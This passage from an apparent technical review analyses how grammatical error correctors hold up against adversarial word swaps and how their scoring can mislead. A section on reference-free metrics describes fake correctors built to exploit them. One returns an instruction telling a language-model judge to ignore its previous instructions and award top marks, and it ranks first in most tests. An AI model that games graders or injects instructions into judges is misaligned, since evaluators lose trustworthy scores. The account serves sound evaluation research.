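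The number of edits also suggests that the scorer used the original source. For every 100 edits in the reference, the Transformer proposed about 64 on the clean set, of which 44 were right. On the synonym set, the published precision and recall imply about 137 proposed edits, of which 33 were right. If the scorer used the altered source, a few synonyms must have made the corrector more than double its editing. Odd words such as "finger" and "carrier wave" may well have prompted some extra edits, but that many seems unlikely. If the scorer used the original source, most of the extra edits are synonyms that the corrector left unchanged.

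This reading would also explain the rise in recall on the back-translated set. When the reverse model happened to repair one of the writer's errors and the corrector left the repair in place, a scorer using the original source would credit the corrector. For example, a corrector that left "Genetic risks do carry consequences" unchanged would get credit for one correct edit, the deletion of "its". It would also be marked as making false edits for "risks" and "do", both of which the reverse model wrote.

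The scorer therefore probably used the original source sentences, though this is an inference. If so, precision fell largely because altered words remained in the output, including those a good editor would have kept. Recall is the better guide because its denominator is still the original set of reference edits. Its drop from 43.9 to 33.1 suggests that the Transformer made about a quarter fewer of those edits than it did on the unaltered sentences. Some of that drop is probably real weakness, and some must come from swaps that changed the writer's own errors and made the original corrections impossible.

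A tester can find out whether a scoring program uses the original or the altered sentences as its source by submitting the altered sentences as the corrector's output. The program will report no edits if it uses the altered sentences, and an edit for every change the tester made if it uses the originals.

### Are the clean and attacked BEA sentences the same?

Tang and colleagues' clean and attacked scores for BEA-2019 may come from different sentences. They copied the clean scores, which are for the private test set, from the papers that introduced each corrector. But in their evaluation data they list the 4,384-sentence development set under the label "BEA-test", so they may have attacked that set instead. The development set also has fewer references per sentence, which lowers scores.

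The scores suggest that Tang and colleagues attacked the BEA test set, not the development set. They separately report that, on the unaltered development set, the BERT version of GECToR has a recall of 50.2% for missing words, 33.2% for wrong words and 38.9% for unnecessary words. Every edit belongs to one of these groups, so overall recall on that set cannot exceed 50.2%. Yet the same corrector's recall on the antonym version of BEA is 54.5%, close to the 55.7% for the clean test set. Antonyms hardly affected its recall on CoNLL-2014 (42.0% before and 42.3% after), so they are unlikely to have raised it on BEA.

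If the attacked sentences came from the test set, only the competition website could have scored the output. It compares submissions with its own copy of the source, so it would have had to score the output against the original sentences.

That would explain some surprising figures. On the Mapping & Rules version of BEA, the Transformer's precision falls from 65.5% to 8.4%, while its recall falls from 59.4% to 37.3%. Taken literally, the lower precision means that only about one in twelve of its edits was right. It seems more likely that the Transformer left many planted errors in place and the website counted each of them as an edit. The paper does not make clear which sentences it used, so the BEA results are weaker evidence than those for CoNLL-2014.

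### Scoring without references

A tester could avoid these problems with references by using one of several metrics that score a correction from the source sentence and the output alone. Such a metric can't mark down "The lad next door likes to ride his bike" for failing to match a reference that has "boy". On a benchmark that ranks 14 correctors, these metrics' correlation with human judgements is above 0.9 in most cases.

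Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, showed that a system can easily exploit these metrics. They built a fake corrector for each of four kinds of metric and compared it with ten real systems on the BEA-2019 development set.

The first metric, SOME, combines three scores from models trained on human ratings:

SOME = 0.55 × grammaticality + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning preservation

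The scoring gives meaning so little weight that the fake corrector can ignore what its input means. Goto and colleagues found that "The weather is mild." had the best grammar and fluency scores among 1.16 million corrected sentences, and returned it for every input.

Scribendi gives a correction 1 point if a language model assigns it lower perplexity than the source and the two sentences still look similar. It gives 0 if nothing has changed and −1 otherwise. To exploit this metric, the fake corrector replaces one word with another that makes the sentence more predictable, whether or not the change fixes an error.

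IMPARA uses one model to rate the quality of the output and another to check that it resembles the source. If the similarity is 0.9 or less, the score is zero. Here the fake corrector searches 3.6 million corrected sentences for the 256 most similar to the input and returns the one with the highest IMPARA score.

The table shows each fake corrector's output for "You will be interesting in this job?" and its score on the whole data set.

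| Metric | Output of the fake corrector | Its score | Best genuine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | The weather is mild. | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | What will be interesting in this job? | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | I hope it will be a suitable job for me. | 0.911 | 0.763 |

The fourth kind of metric asks a language model to rate corrections from 1 to 5. Instead of a correction, the fake corrector returned an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and award a 5. Goto and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, testing each model with whole sentences and with lists of edits. The fake corrector came first in five of the six combinations and seventh out of 14 when GPT-4o-mini judged lists of edits.

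They also tried averaging each system's rank over several metrics, since a trick that exploits one metric usually fails on the others. They consider this an effective short-term defence, but their results are less encouraging. When they combined SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, the system built to exploit IMPARA still came fifth out of 14, ahead of six genuine systems. In a broader combination that included the language-model judges, the system that returned an instruction came sixth.

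These results show which faults the metrics miss, although nobody would deploy a corrector that answers every sentence with a remark about the weather. The correctors in adversarial tests aren't designed to exploit the metric, but some of the same gaps would affect their scores on altered sentences.

In the sentence about an evil law that should be ill defined, a good corrector changes "A evil" to "An evil" and keeps the meaning, while a worse one restores "A good law should be clear". SOME would probably score the second correction higher, because it reads more naturally and even a complete loss of meaning lowers the score by only 0.02. Scribendi has a similar bias. If an altered sentence has no errors, a corrector that rightly leaves it unchanged scores 0, while one that replaces an unusual word with a more predictable one can score 1. These metrics would therefore give over-correction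 higher scores in the cases where a tester wants to detect it.

Language-model judges are the most promising of the four, because a tester can instruct them to penalise changes of meaning, and current models are better at interpreting text than the three that Goto and colleagues tested. But the high correlations with human judgement come from ordinary corrections of ordinary learner sentences. Before relying on such a judge for altered sentences, a tester would need to compare its ratings of those sentences with human ratings, and include some sentences that a corrector should leave unchanged.

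## How sequence-to-sequence and edit-based correctors fared

Tang and colleagues tested seven correctors with all four kinds of attack on all four standard test sets. The scoring problems make the size of each drop hard to trust, but the differences between correctors are more informative because they were all scored the same way. Nobody seems to have compared the two architectures under attack on this scale since.

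### The scores on CoNLL-2014

Of the seven correctors, all published between 2019 and 2021, four are sequence-to-sequence models and three are versions of GECToR. BERT-fuse resembles the plain Transformer but also uses BERT's vectors for the source sentence. BART starts from a model pre-trained to restore damaged text. LM-Critic was trained without human corrections.

The table gives F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 for these correctors before Tang and colleagues gave them any extra training.

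| Corrector | Clean | Mapping & Rules | Synonyms | Back-translation | Antonyms | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 61.8 | 36.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 34.9 |
| BERT-fuse | 62.6 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 | 40.5 | 34.1 |
| BART | 62.6 | 36.8 | 24.4 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| LM-Critic | 55.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 34.5 |
| GECToR (BERT) | 63.0 | 39.9 | 28.8 | 35.9 | 45.1 | 37.4 |
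| GECToR (RoBERTa) | 62.9 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 39.0 |
| GECToR (XLNet) | 65.3 | 42.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 48.1 | 40.1 |

Every attack lowered every corrector's score by at least 15 points. For six of the seven correctors, synonym substitutions lowered the score most and antonym substitutions least, perhaps because many words have no antonym and were left unchanged.

The exception, LM-Critic's 32.7 on the synonym version of CoNLL-2014, is probably a copying mistake. Its precision and recall (33.0 and 31.3) are almost the same as its figures for Mapping & Rules (33.1 and 30.8). On the synonym versions of the other three test sets, LM-Critic did worst of all seven correctors. If it also did worst on CoNLL-2014, its real score there was 24 or less, and its average under attack was 32 or less.

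The GECToR (BERT) scores for Mapping & Rules are also inconsistent. The published precision of 35.6 and recall of 41.6 give an F0.5 of 36.7, not the published 39.9. If the F0.5 is the misprint, this version of GECToR did no better than the Transformer on that attack.

The edit-based correctors scored higher under attack, averaging 37.4 to 40.1, compared with 34.1 to 35.0 for the sequence-to-sequence correctors. On the other test sets, the lowest edit-based average also beat the highest sequence-to-sequence average, on BEA-2019 (25.7 against 23.4), on FCE (34.2 against 31.4) and, barely, on JFLEG (45.7 against 45.4, measured in GLEU). Higher clean scores cannot explain the lead on JFLEG. GECToR (XLNet) had the second-lowest clean score there, 56.0, but the highest average under attack, 47.3, while BERT-fuse fell from the highest clean score, 61.3, to 45.4 under attack.

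Using a pre-trained model did not by itself protect against attack. BERT-fuse and BART scored slightly higher than the plain Transformer on clean text, but under attack the three were within a point of each other. The closest thing to a controlled comparison of architectures is between BERT-fuse and GECToR (BERT), which use the same pre-trained model. GECToR scored 3.3 points higher on average under attack, or about 2.5 if the suspicious 39.9 should be 36.7. Their training data differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

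### How much of the lead comes from the attack

Recall, which leftover altered words distort less than F0.5, gives a clearer comparison.

| Corrector | Clean | Mapping & Rules | Synonyms | Back-translation | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 43.9 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 48.9 | 39.0 |
| BERT-fuse | 45.6 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 48.2 | 36.2 |
| BART | 45.0 | 37.4 | 31.2 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| LM-Critic | 35.6 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 49.1 | 32.3 |
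| GECToR (BERT) | 42.0 | 41.6 | 37.3 | 50.2 | 42.3 |
| GECToR (RoBERTa) | 47.2 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| GECToR (XLNet) | 40.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 47.1 |

The last row makes no sense as it stands, because GECToR (XLNet) appears to have made more of the original corrections after every attack than before. Adding errors to a sentence should not help a corrector fix the errors already there.

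The likely explanation is a change of settings. Tang and colleagues copied the clean CoNLL-2014 scores from the original papers. GECToR's developers had tuned it for precision, which lowered its recall from 49.9 to about 40. If Tang and colleagues ran the altered sentences without that tuning, the XLNet version's recall should be compared with 49.9. It then falls by 4.6 points on Mapping & Rules, 7.9 on synonyms and 2.8 on antonyms. The RoBERTa version, whose clean recall shows no sign of the same problem, loses 4.6, 8.4 and 3.4 points respectively. The two sets of drops are similar enough to make this explanation convincing, though it remains an inference.

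Most of the RoBERTa version's lead in recall over the Transformer existed before any attack. The lead was 3.3 points before the attacks and 4.8 to 5.7 points on the three attacks that replace chosen words, so the attacks added only 1.5 to 2.4 points. They added 3 to 6 points to its lead over BERT-fuse and BART.

The scoring also favours a corrector that edits freely. On an attack set, leftover altered words already make precision very low, so a few more needless edits barely reduce it, while the higher recall raises the score. This probably explains some of the edit-based correctors' lead in F0.5.

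The seven correctors have similar recall on the back-translated set, between 48.2 and 51.8. On clean text their recall ranges from 35.6 to 47.2, if XLNet keeps its precision settings. LM-Critic gains 13.5 points on the back-translated set and overtakes the Transformer, which gains 5. Repairs by the reverse model and earlier training on similar errors could both have narrowed the differences.

Precision and recall also suggest that the correctors shared one attack set. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of edits the scorer counted in a corrector's output for each edit in the reference. For six correctors, this ratio is between 1.34 and 1.37 on the synonym set, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 on clean text. Such similar ratios would be surprising if each corrector had its own set with its own number of swaps. LM-Critic's ratio is 0.95, close to its 0.93 on Mapping & Rules, which is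 another reason to suspect a copied row. If a sequence-to-sequence corrector's probabilities determined which words to attack in the shared set, GECToR had an easier test.

### Repairing the planted errors

The two architectures had nearly the same recovery rate, which measures only the attacked words. When each sentence had one attacked word, the sequence-to-sequence correctors restored 34.7% on average and the edit-based ones 35.3%. With two attacked words the averages were 24.8% and 25.2%, and with three they were 16.3% and 16.8%.

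Tang and colleagues' table does not support their claim that the sequence-to-sequence correctors were "obviously better" on this measure. With one attacked word, BART had the best result but the Transformer had the worst. Even after the extra training, the averages with one attacked word differed by only 1.3 percentage points (36.8% and 35.5%).

When three words were attacked, the correctors restored all three in 3.7% to 5.3% of the sentences. If the successes were independent, the correctors' word-level rates of 15% to 18% would predict about a tenth of that. The successes may have been concentrated in easy sentences, but the probable counting error in the word-level rates is a simpler explanation. That error cannot affect the rates for a single attacked word. Cubing each corrector's single-word rate gives 3.5% to 5.6%, and each result is within 0.7 percentage points of that corrector's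 reported sentence rate.

The edit-based correctors were no better than the sequence-to-sequence ones at repairing the damage from the attack, but in the rest of the sentence they made more of the corrections that the original text needed.

### Two explanations

Tang and colleagues explain the differences with examples in which GECToR (BERT) stays closer to the source than the Transformer does. Given "I was very frethend", GECToR writes "frightened" and the Transformer writes "free". Given "I thank you about my normal day", GECToR changes only "about" to "for", while the Transformer writes "I am thankful for my normal day". They conclude that edit-based correctors tend to preserve a sentence's structure and meaning, while sequence-to-sequence correctors over-interpret the sentence.

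This fairly describes how the two architectures usually behave, but it explains the attack results poorly. The examples come from training sentences that the correctors kept getting wrong, not from attacked sentences. If restraint were GECToR's main advantage, it should lead mostly on precision, with similar or lower recall, but on the attack sets it leads on both. Restraint can also leave errors uncorrected, as when GECToR returns another of the examples, "I have every day, holding a pillow in bed", unchanged.

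Tang and colleagues also point to GECToR's fixed list of tags, mainly to explain why edit-based correctors gained so little from their extra training. They expect this limit to matter little on the standard test sets, whose errors the list covers well, and more on unfamiliar text.

Tests other than the attacks give some evidence for such a limit. On the unaltered BEA-2019 development set, GECToR (BERT) found 50.2% of the missing words and punctuation marks, compared with 30.2% for the Transformer. Most of that advantage seems to come from punctuation, where recall was 55.6% against 25.5%. For words that needed replacing, GECToR was slightly behind, with 33.2% against 35.5%. GECToR also did clearly worse than an older sequence-to-sequence model on the teachers' sentences in the test by Koyama and colleagues.

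GECToR restored just as many planted words as the sequence-to-sequence correctors, so its tag list does not appear to have been a serious handicap under attack. That may be because Mapping & Rules takes most of its errors from learner data, where the right replacement is usually a common word with its own tag. An attack that used rarer words would test this limit better.

### Rules or remembered corrections

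A corrector might learn that a singular subject needs a singular verb, or it might only memorise that "run" often becomes "runs". An attacker could make a corrector that had only memorised its corrections fail by using a new word. In *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, Mita and Yanaka (2021) tested whether an ordinary sequence-to-sequence Transformer learns the rules or memorises corrections.

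A correction pattern is a wrong word together with its replacement, such as "run" and "runs". In the seen condition, patterns from the training data appeared in new sentences. In the unseen condition, the errors were of the same type, but their patterns were missing from the training data. The words themselves were still familiar. For example, "smiles" might have appeared in many correct sentences during training, but never as a correction of "smile".

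Mita and Yanaka generated 50,000 artificial sentence pairs for each type of error, using a small grammar with fifteen words for each part of speech. They also sorted about two million pairs of real learner sentences by correction pattern. The table gives F0.5 for both datasets.

| Type of error | Artificial example | Artificial, seen | Artificial, unseen | Real, seen | Real, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
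| Subject-verb agreement | "Every white dog run" | 99.6 | 46.1 | 87.8 | 6.3 |
| Verb form | "Some white dogs running" | 99.2 | 56.9 | 86.4 | 6.3 |
| Word order | "White every dog ran" | 99.1 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 9.3 |
| Word formation | "ran quick" | 98.4 | 29.4 | 87.8 | 3.8 |
| Noun number | "Every dogs ran" | 97.5 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 12.5 |

The result is clearer on the artificial data, which use only a few dozen words and very simple sentences. The model corrected agreement almost perfectly for verbs it had trained on, but its score fell by more than half on other verbs. Performance fell least on word order errors, probably because correcting them only requires moving words already in the sentence.

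The collapse on real data exaggerates the problem. Mita and Yanaka built the unseen condition from error patterns that occurred only once in the whole data set. A mistake that appears once in two million sentence pairs probably involves a rare word, a strange misspelling or a questionable annotation, so it would be harder to correct even for a model that knew the rule. They treat the real data only as a supplement, for the related reason that they had much less control over its vocabulary.

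The model usually detected the unseen errors. In the artificial data, it made edits in the right place for all five types but often inserted the wrong word. It also learned quickly from examples. For the pattern "smile" to "smiles", F0.5 rose from 44.2 with no training examples to 48.1 with one and 58.8 with two.

This finding suggests that edit-based correctors have an advantage, though Mita and Yanaka did not test this. To correct "smile", GECToR only has to choose the tag that changes the verb's form, which it may have learned from thousands of other verbs. Software then produces the new spelling.

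Mita and Yanaka left out pre-trained models because nobody could check which patterns such a model had already seen. It is doubtful that their findings apply to these stronger systems, although they expect them to because the basic architecture is the same. *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (2022) examined whether BERT's internal vectors contain information about agreement errors. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of sentences without most of the test verbs detected errors in those verbs about as well as a classifier that had seen them, provided that the training set was medium or large. This shows that pre-training can supply knowledge that is not tied to particular verbs. It does not prove that a corrector built on BERT would choose the right word, because the study tested only detection, which Mita and Yanaka's model also managed.

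Unrepairable changes and difficult word choices are more plausible reasons for the low scores on Mapping & Rules than unfamiliar error patterns. Tang and colleagues built their table of errors from the same learner corpora they list as training data, so most correctors had probably been trained on many of the planted mistakes, yet they restored only about a third of the attacked words. Unfamiliarity may matter more on the synonym set, since few of its swaps resemble learners' mistakes.

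### The test of GPT-3.5

Tang and colleagues also tested one large language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022. They prompted it, with and without worked examples, to correct CoNLL-2014 and three attacked versions. The table compares the Transformer's results with those the language model produced when given examples.

| Version of CoNLL-2014 | Transformer, recall | Transformer, F0.5 | GPT-3.5, recall | GPT-3.5, F0.5 |
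|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.9 | 61.8 | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Mapping & Rules | 37.8 | 36.7 | 48.0 | 30.6 |
| "Vector-based" | 36.0 | 28.0 | 46.6 | 28.4 |
| Back-translation | 48.9 | 35.3 | 49.7 | 29.2 |

The paper never defines the "vector-based" attack, and the Transformer's scores on it match none of the four main attacks. In the zero-shot results (those without worked examples), the rows for Mapping & Rules and the vector-based attack have the same precision (27.6) and recall (48.2) but different F0.5 scores, 28.1 and 30.2. Only 30.2 is consistent with that precision and recall, so at least one figure in the Mapping & Rules row is also wrong.

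When prompted with examples, GPT-3.5 lost between 4 and 6.4 points of F0.5, whereas the Transformer lost between 25 and 34. These drops overstate the difference in robustness because GPT-3.5 started from a much lower score. Its precision on clean text was only 32.1, since it rewrote far more than the references did. Recall is a more reasonable comparison, and by that measure GPT-3.5 was somewhat more robust. It kept 92% of its clean recall on Mapping & Rules and 89% on the vector-based set, while the Transformer kept 86% and 82%.

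In the abstract of the conference version, Tang and colleagues conclude that large language models "inevitably" do worse on adversarial examples. One model with a poor starting score is weak evidence for such a general claim. Prompted models also score lower on these benchmarks than fine-tuned ones. When Labib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the unaltered BEA-2019 development set, it scored 45.9 with a prompt alone and 66.0 after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned language model would match or exceed the older correctors' clean scores, so its losses under attack would be much easier to compare with theirs.

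### Language models in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a language model on Tang and colleagues' attack sets. The closest is *CoCoGEC*, which measures the same recovery rates but takes its sentences from TEM-8, a Chinese exam for university students of English. These results are for Qwen3-8B without the additional robustness training.

| Attacked words per sentence | F0.5 | Words restored | Sentences fully restored |
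|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.7 | 30.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 20.3 | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 18.5% | 3.9% |

F0.5 rises as the attack gets stronger, but this does not show that the model is more robust. The score probably rises because each planted error gives the model another chance to make a correct edit, while the number of needless edits stays about the same.

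The share of restored words seems to contain the same counting error as Tang and colleagues' results. Multiplied by the number of attacked words, it gives about 0.92 restored words per sentence with three attacked words, 0.94 with four and 0.92 with five. This total should rise with the number of errors, but it would stay flat if the program stopped counting at the first failure. The sentence rates for two to five attacked words are all consistent with a model that restores each word 52% to 55% of the time. The 27.4% rate for a single attacked word is not, and *CoCoGEC* does not explain why. Qwen3-8B may therefore have restored anywhere from a quarter to a half of the attacked words, which can't be compared directly with the older correctors' 35% because the text was different.

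*CoCoGEC* also tested several models on sentences whose errors stayed the same while the surrounding text changed. The researchers used altered versions of sentences from three sources and had GPT-4 add error-free sentences before and after them. The last column gives the share of altered TEM-8 versions in which the corrector made the same corrections as in the original.

| Corrector | F0.5, BEA-2019 | F0.5, CoNLL-2014 | F0.5, TEM-8 | Same corrections, TEM-8 |
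|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR-large | 26.4 | 22.1 | 38.4 | 64.3% |
| T5-large | 28.9 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 53.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 25.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 33.8 | 48.6 | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.2 | 30.7 | 49.6 | not reported |

The edit-based GECToR scores 13 points higher than T5, a sequence-to-sequence corrector, on TEM-8, but about two points lower on each of the other two sets. It is also more consistent than T5, although a corrector that makes few edits has fewer chances to be inconsistent. GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model score highest on all three sets. The table doesn't include the language models' scores on the unaltered sentences, so it doesn't show how much the changes lowered their scores.

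Small changes to a sentence could still make GPT-4o's corrections worse. One source sentence begins "The key to comfort a person" and later has "instead of look for common ground", which GPT-4o correctly changed to "instead look for common ground". When the researchers added "sad" before "person", a change unrelated to the error, GPT-4o wrote "instead of looking for common ground", which is ungrammatical in that sentence.

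*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied language models outside grammar correction, examining why they often continue a text correctly despite deleted, replaced or misspelled words. Small models developed this ability even when their training text contained no damage. A simple classifier using only the state of a model's first layer could predict with moderate success which damaged inputs would lead to a wrong answer (an average score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a model can continue a text correctly despite a misspelled word and still be unable to return a corrected sentence.

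*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) comes closer to correction. It tested models with eight billion parameters on texts with some tokens replaced by random ones, and counted the damaged tokens each model repaired and the sound tokens it spoiled. With half of the tokens damaged, the DSL-LLaDA model repaired about eleven for every sound one it spoiled. A rival, XDLM, had the highest repair rate but repaired only 0.61 damaged tokens for every sound one it spoiled. Random tokens don't resemble learners' mistakes, but the same count would be useful when testing grammar correctors against attacks, because the recovery rate ignores damage to the rest of the sentence.

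## Changing the context by hand and leaving the errors alone

For the RobustGEC benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had people change words unrelated to the errors, to test whether a corrector still makes the same corrections. In their opening example, a corrector built on T5 rightly changed "play" to "playing" in "I like play basketball" but left "He loves play basketball" unchanged, although it contains the same error. It also changed "I like play hockey" to "I like playing ice hockey", which fixes the error but changes the meaning if the writer meant field hockey.

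### How the annotators changed the sentences

The benchmark has 5,000 cases. Each consists of an original sentence with its correction and five variants of the pair.

| Source | Cases | Cases with errors | Average words | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | 1,312 | 1,176 | 23.0 | 2.60 |
| BEA-2019 development set (part) | 2,503 | 1,687 | 21.0 | 3.12 |
| TEM-8 | 1,185 | 1,184 | 30.7 | 1.47 |

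Experts wrote the errors in the TEM-8 exam to test particular points of grammar, so most have one definite correction, unlike the errors in student essays. The other two sources supply nearly all of the 953 error-free cases. A corrector should leave all six versions of each error-free case unchanged.

Ten annotators who had English degrees and had passed TEM-8 wrote the variants. ERRANT highlighted the errors, and the annotators could replace, insert or delete anything else as long as they added no errors and left the original ones unchanged. One source sentence is "Now, all he has to do is turn the radio or TV", which lacks "on" after "turn". One variant has "we have" instead of "he has", and another adds "and play music" at the end. In both, the missing "on" is still the only error. The reference for each variant contains the same change to the context.

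Each case has five variants, each written by a different annotator. The annotators made 1.29 edits per variant on average, preferred replacing words to inserting or deleting them, and mostly changed nouns and verbs.

Annotators had to reach 90% accuracy in a trial before taking part, and an experienced reviewer checked every submission. Two judges then inspected 300 variants and found that 97.3% had no new errors and 99.3% kept the original errors unchanged. That is far better than the automatic word swaps in Tang and colleagues' printed examples. But each case has five variants, so if 2.7% of variants contain a new error and these are scattered at random, about 13% of cases have at least one. A perfect corrector would fix the new error and appear inconsistent, so the highest realistic score for full consistency is nearer 87% than 100%.

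None of the annotators was a native speaker of English, so Zhang and colleagues had native speakers write variants for 100 cases as a check. BART's consistency scores on the two sets differed by less than a point.

### Two measures of consistency

The Context Robustness Score (CRS) is the share of cases in which the corrector makes the same corrections in all six versions. The pair-wise score (P-CRS) compares each variant with its original separately:

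CRS = consistent cases / all cases

P-CRS = variants corrected like their original / all variants

If a corrector treats four of the five variants like the original, the case adds nothing to CRS but counts as 4/5 towards P-CRS.

CRS is much stricter than P-CRS because it counts a case as consistent only if all five variants match the original. BART's P-CRS is 85.4%. If each variant had that chance of matching, independently of the others, all five would match in 0.854⁵, or about 45%, of cases, which is close to the reported CRS of 43.5%. BART is therefore inconsistent in more than half of the cases even though it treats 85% of the variants like the original. In the inconsistent cases, it treated an average of only 1.3 of the five variants differently from the original.

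The reported CRS is below 45%, which is a little surprising. If some sentences were simply harder than others, the failures would cluster in them and more cases would have no failures, pushing CRS above 45%. The lower figure suggests that the five changes to a sentence differ a lot in how disruptive they are, and that many cases fail because of a single disruptive change.

Neither measure checks whether the corrections are right. A corrector that never edits scores 100% on both, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but its F0.5 is zero. Consistent mistakes also count as successes. In the *CoCoGEC* example where adding "sad" led GPT-4o into a mistake, GECToR, T5 and Qwen3-8B made the same mistake with and without "sad", so that pair of sentences counts against GPT-4o and in favour of the other three.

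Zhang and colleagues therefore also report three F0.5 scores. The first is the ordinary score on the original sentences. For the other two, they pick the versions of each case with the highest and lowest F0.5, and score the test set on each selection. A gap between these two scores also indicates inconsistency. Any variation in the output makes the gap large, because a corrector that repairs a sentence's only error in five versions and misses it in the sixth gets full marks for that sentence in one selection and none in the other.

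### Results for five correctors

Zhang and colleagues tested BART, GECToR, SynGEC (BART with added information from a grammatical parser), a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, and ChatGPT. They trained the first four on the same 2.4 million sentence pairs, so their comparison is better controlled than Tang and colleagues'. For ChatGPT, they used the April 2023 gpt-3.5-turbo model and prompted it to correct explicit mistakes. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

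| Corrector | F0.5, originals | F0.5, best versions | F0.5, worst versions | CRS | P-CRS | Edits per 100 in references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 50.5 | 59.0 | 34.8 | 43.5 | 85.4 | 69 |
| SynGEC | 51.6 | 59.9 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 85.3 | 69 |
| GECToR | 49.3 | 57.6 | 33.9 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64 |
| LLaMA | 48.3 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 38.9 | 83.3 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | 38.9 | 48.8 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 75.2 | 134 |

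The gap between the best and worst versions was 24 to 26 points for every corrector. GECToR was the most consistent and ChatGPT was by far the least consistent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GECToR does better because it predicts each edit independently, whereas a changed word can disturb a sequence-to-sequence corrector in both the encoder and the decoder. For LLaMA and ChatGPT, they point to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded text. A simpler explanation is how many edits each corrector makes (last column), since every edit is one more thing that can differ between two versions of a sentence. Ranking the correctors from fewest edits to most gives the same order as ranking them from highest CRS to lowest, although BART and SynGEC are practically tied on both.

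ChatGPT made almost twice as many edits as BART, which could explain the whole difference in their P-CRS. If each edit were equally likely to change, doubling the number of edits would lower BART's score from 85.4% to 0.854², or 73%, which is close to ChatGPT's actual 75.2%. By this rough estimate, ChatGPT seems to have been about as stable per edit as BART. Zhang and colleagues also have direct evidence that editing less helps. When they added a bias towards GECToR's "keep" tag, its CRS rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on the half of the benchmark they used for that test.

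They also conclude that accuracy and consistency need not go together, because most of the correctors scored highest on the BEA-2019 cases but were least consistent there. The finding about consistency holds when it is measured by P-CRS, with four of the five correctors doing worst on BEA-2019. By CRS, four of the five did worst on CoNLL-2014, so the choice of measure also affects how the sources rank.

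The table doesn't show whether the changes made the corrections worse on average, because a change can help as well as harm and Zhang and colleagues give no average score for the variants. *CoCoGEC* reports one for a different version of GECToR, on the TEM-8 part of the benchmark. Word-level changes, presumably the annotators' variants, lowered F0.5 from 55.6 to 53.0 but recall only from 38.7 to 38.3. GECToR therefore repaired almost the same share of errors as before, though not always the same errors, and made somewhat more needless edits. These losses are far smaller than the effects reported for planted errors and synonym swaps, even allowing for the faults in how those were scored.

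### Which changes disturb the corrections

Using P-CRS, Zhang and colleagues found that insertions and deletions led to inconsistent corrections much more often than replacements did, which they attribute to changes in sentence structure. In one of their examples, GECToR correctly changed "bump up" to "bump into" in "Such people never bump up other people". When an annotator added "because they are very careful" to the end, GECToR left "bump up" unchanged. This is clearly a failure, because the addition gives no reason to keep "up".

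For sentences with one error and one change, the researchers also counted the words between them and found that corrections were less stable when the two were close. Some of this instability is reasonable, because neighbouring words often determine which correction is best. A nearby change can leave the old correction valid but make a different one preferable.

The four correctors trained on the same data were clearly less consistent when a replacement word appeared fewer than ten times in those data. ChatGPT showed no such pattern, as one would expect, since these counts are a poor guide to which words it had seen in its own training.

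The result for rare words is the best evidence that unfamiliar context causes problems for correctors, but it can arise in two ways. The corrector may stop repairing the original error, as with "He loves play basketball", or it may repair the error but also wrongly change the unfamiliar word, as with "ice hockey". P-CRS counts both as inconsistent, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate them.

### Spurious cues or equally good corrections

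Zhang and colleagues suspect that correctors rely on spurious cues rather than an understanding of grammar. Spurious cues are features that accompany a correction in the training data without being the reason for it. For instance, the T5 corrector might have learned to write "playing" after "I like" without learning that "loves" needs the same form. That would explain the basketball example and some of the trouble with rare words.

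Mita and Yanaka give this idea indirect support, since their Transformer corrected familiar mistakes far better than unfamiliar ones of the same type. They varied the mistake itself, whereas RobustGEC varies the words around it. But surroundings mattered in their tests too, since F0.5 on unfamiliar noun-number errors in real sentences was 24.2 when the error was the only one in the sentence and 12.5 when there were others. However, other errors disturb a sentence much more than a harmless change of noun does, and their model was not pre-trained.

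The other possibility is that a sentence has several good corrections and the corrector switches between them. One CoNLL-2014 essay contains the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One official annotator wrote "especially true for people" and the other "especially relevant to people". Suppose a corrector gives the first correction a probability of 0.31 and the second 0.30. Replacing "overseas" with "abroad" might shift these to 0.30 and 0.31. The output would change, and CRS would count the case as a failure even though both corrections are acceptable. F0.5 would not reveal this scoring mistake, because each version of the sentence has only one reference.

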